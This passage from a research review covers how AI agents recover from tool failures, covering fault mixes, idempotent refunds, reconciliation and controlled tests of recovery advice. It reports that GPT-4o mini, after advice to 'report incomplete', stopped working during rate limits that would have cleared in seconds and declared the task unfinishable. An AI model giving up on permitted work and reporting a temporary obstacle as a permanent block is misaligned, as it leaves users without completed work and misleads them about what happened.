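I think the studies mostly agree that current agents cope well with occasional errors that clear on a retry, but badly with permanent failures and plausible wrong data. We don't yet know how common each kind of fault is in real use. MCP-Injector's mix of faults comes from bug reports and discussions about 1,774 open-source tool servers, but people are much more likely to report a permanent bug than a timeout that went away, so Iannillo and colleagues treat their mix as a stress test.

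The overall recovery rate can depend heavily on the mix of faults. At ToolMaze's average recovery rates, agents would recover from 75% of faults if nine in ten were explicit and temporary and the rest were silent and permanent. They would recover from only 24% if nine in ten were silent and permanent and the rest were explicit and temporary. The shop should count the faults in its own logs before it trusts any single figure for fault tolerance, keeping in mind that this count will miss some silent faults.

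### When the outcome is unknown

Some tool errors don't show whether the agent's action took effect. Suppose the refund tool times out on ticket 902. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have sent the $38 but the confirmation got lost. The agent receives the same error in both cases. If it tries again, it may pay the customer twice, but if it treats the refund as complete, the customer may get nothing.

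An evaluator should therefore inject both versions of the timeout. An agent that always retries will pass only the first, and one that always assumes success will pass only the second. An agent that reads the order before doing anything else will pass both, provided the order record is up to date.

The scaffold and the tools can also handle much of the recovery. One method is to make requests idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, the scaffold attaches the same identifier to every attempt at one refund, and the payment service ignores any request whose identifier it has already processed. Another method is reconciliation, in which the scaffold checks the payment service's records after a failure to see whether the refund went through.

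*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these methods separately. The study replayed 96 stored model responses through several versions of a scaffold, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. The trials used no live model, so they tested only the scaffold and not how well a model would choose its next step.

The full version kept a durable record of each action, used stable identifiers and reconciled after failures. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it never repeated an action. Each of three simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of the 200. This difference is expected, because the simpler versions had no protection against duplicates.

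In a supplementary experiment with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but never a status change that was valid only from a particular earlier status. The first attempt had already changed the status, so the second failed the check. The shop could protect refunds similarly by rejecting any refund on an order that already has one, although this would also block a legitimate second refund.

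The more informative comparison is with a version that lacks only reconciliation. That version still produced no duplicates. But when the scaffold crashed after the action and before recording it, the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials without reconciliation and in none with it. Avoiding duplicates therefore isn't enough for recovery. Without reconciliation, the customer has received exactly one refund, but the shop doesn't know that and can't close the ticket.

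Xu counts a recovery as successful only if the restarted system reaches the correct final state without human help. In dedicated recovery trials, the full version recovered successfully in all 138 applicable cases, with a median time of 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 seconds on Linux. The two machines had different hardware, so this isn't a comparison of operating systems.

The full version of the protection handled about 42 actions per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest version. The full version also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so when saving failed, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The slowdown would hardly matter for a refund agent that spends several seconds on each model call.

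The trials all reuse 24 constructed cases, so 0 failures in 200 trials doesn't establish a very low failure rate. The protection also depends on the payment service honoring the identifiers. If it ignores them, the scaffold has to check the order before every retry.

### Testing recovery advice

Developers often try to improve an agent's recovery by giving it advice, such as a list of the steps it still has to finish. Delivering the advice usually gives the agent another turn, which may help by itself. A fair test of the advice therefore needs a control in which the agent gets the same extra turn but no advice.

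*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test recovery advice without a control. Agents had to create an issue and a report in a private copy of GitLab, a service for managing code. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 44 of 144 runs with only basic recovery rules, 89 with advice, and 93 with a neutral message that simply invited the agent to take another turn. Without the neutral message for comparison, the advice would have looked excellent.

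Even the gain from the neutral condition didn't come entirely from the message. In 14 of the runs that succeeded under that condition but failed without it, the agent never received the message. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these differences.

Gupta's main study compares advice directly with a neutral reminder, using 216 planned pairs of runs for each of three models. Both conditions used the same rule for when the agent got another turn.

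| Model | Change in success with advice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −8.33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 points |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.06 points |

Because some results are missing, the direction of the last two is unclear. For GPT-4o mini, the advice turned 20 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes. All 20 new failures involved a rate limit that would have cleared within one or five seconds. Each time, the agent made no more tool calls after receiving the advice and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended by telling it to "report incomplete" if a required step remained blocked, so the agent may have treated a short wait as a permanent block. Gupta notes that the message had several parts and that the study can't show which one caused the failures.

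The tasks belong to only three families, so it's uncertain whether the 8.33 points would carry over to other kinds of tasks. A test that treats each family as one unit gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three families. Advice also harmed the performance of a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In a similar comparison, this time during bursts of server errors, it turned 17 successes into failures and no failures into successes.

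A later policy worked better. It gave GPT-4o mini advice about its next step, along with information from the scaffold's records, such as whether a request had gone through despite a lost response. The agent reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 with the neutral message. The information may have helped more than the advice, because it resolves the same uncertainty as reconciliation. The scaffold has this information only if it received the response itself.

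In tests of the same policy, Claude Opus 5.5 finished every recoverable task with either message, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same wherever the result was known. These tasks therefore can't be used to determine whether the policy would help stronger models on harder tasks.

Neither ToolMaze's warning nor RetryRealistic's monitor was compared with a neutral control of this kind. The monitor lets the agent revise its answer, which might have corrected some mistakes even if the message had said only "check your answer again". If the shop wants to tell its agent how to handle failed refunds, it should compare that advice with a plain reminder on the same tickets, including some where nothing goes wrong.
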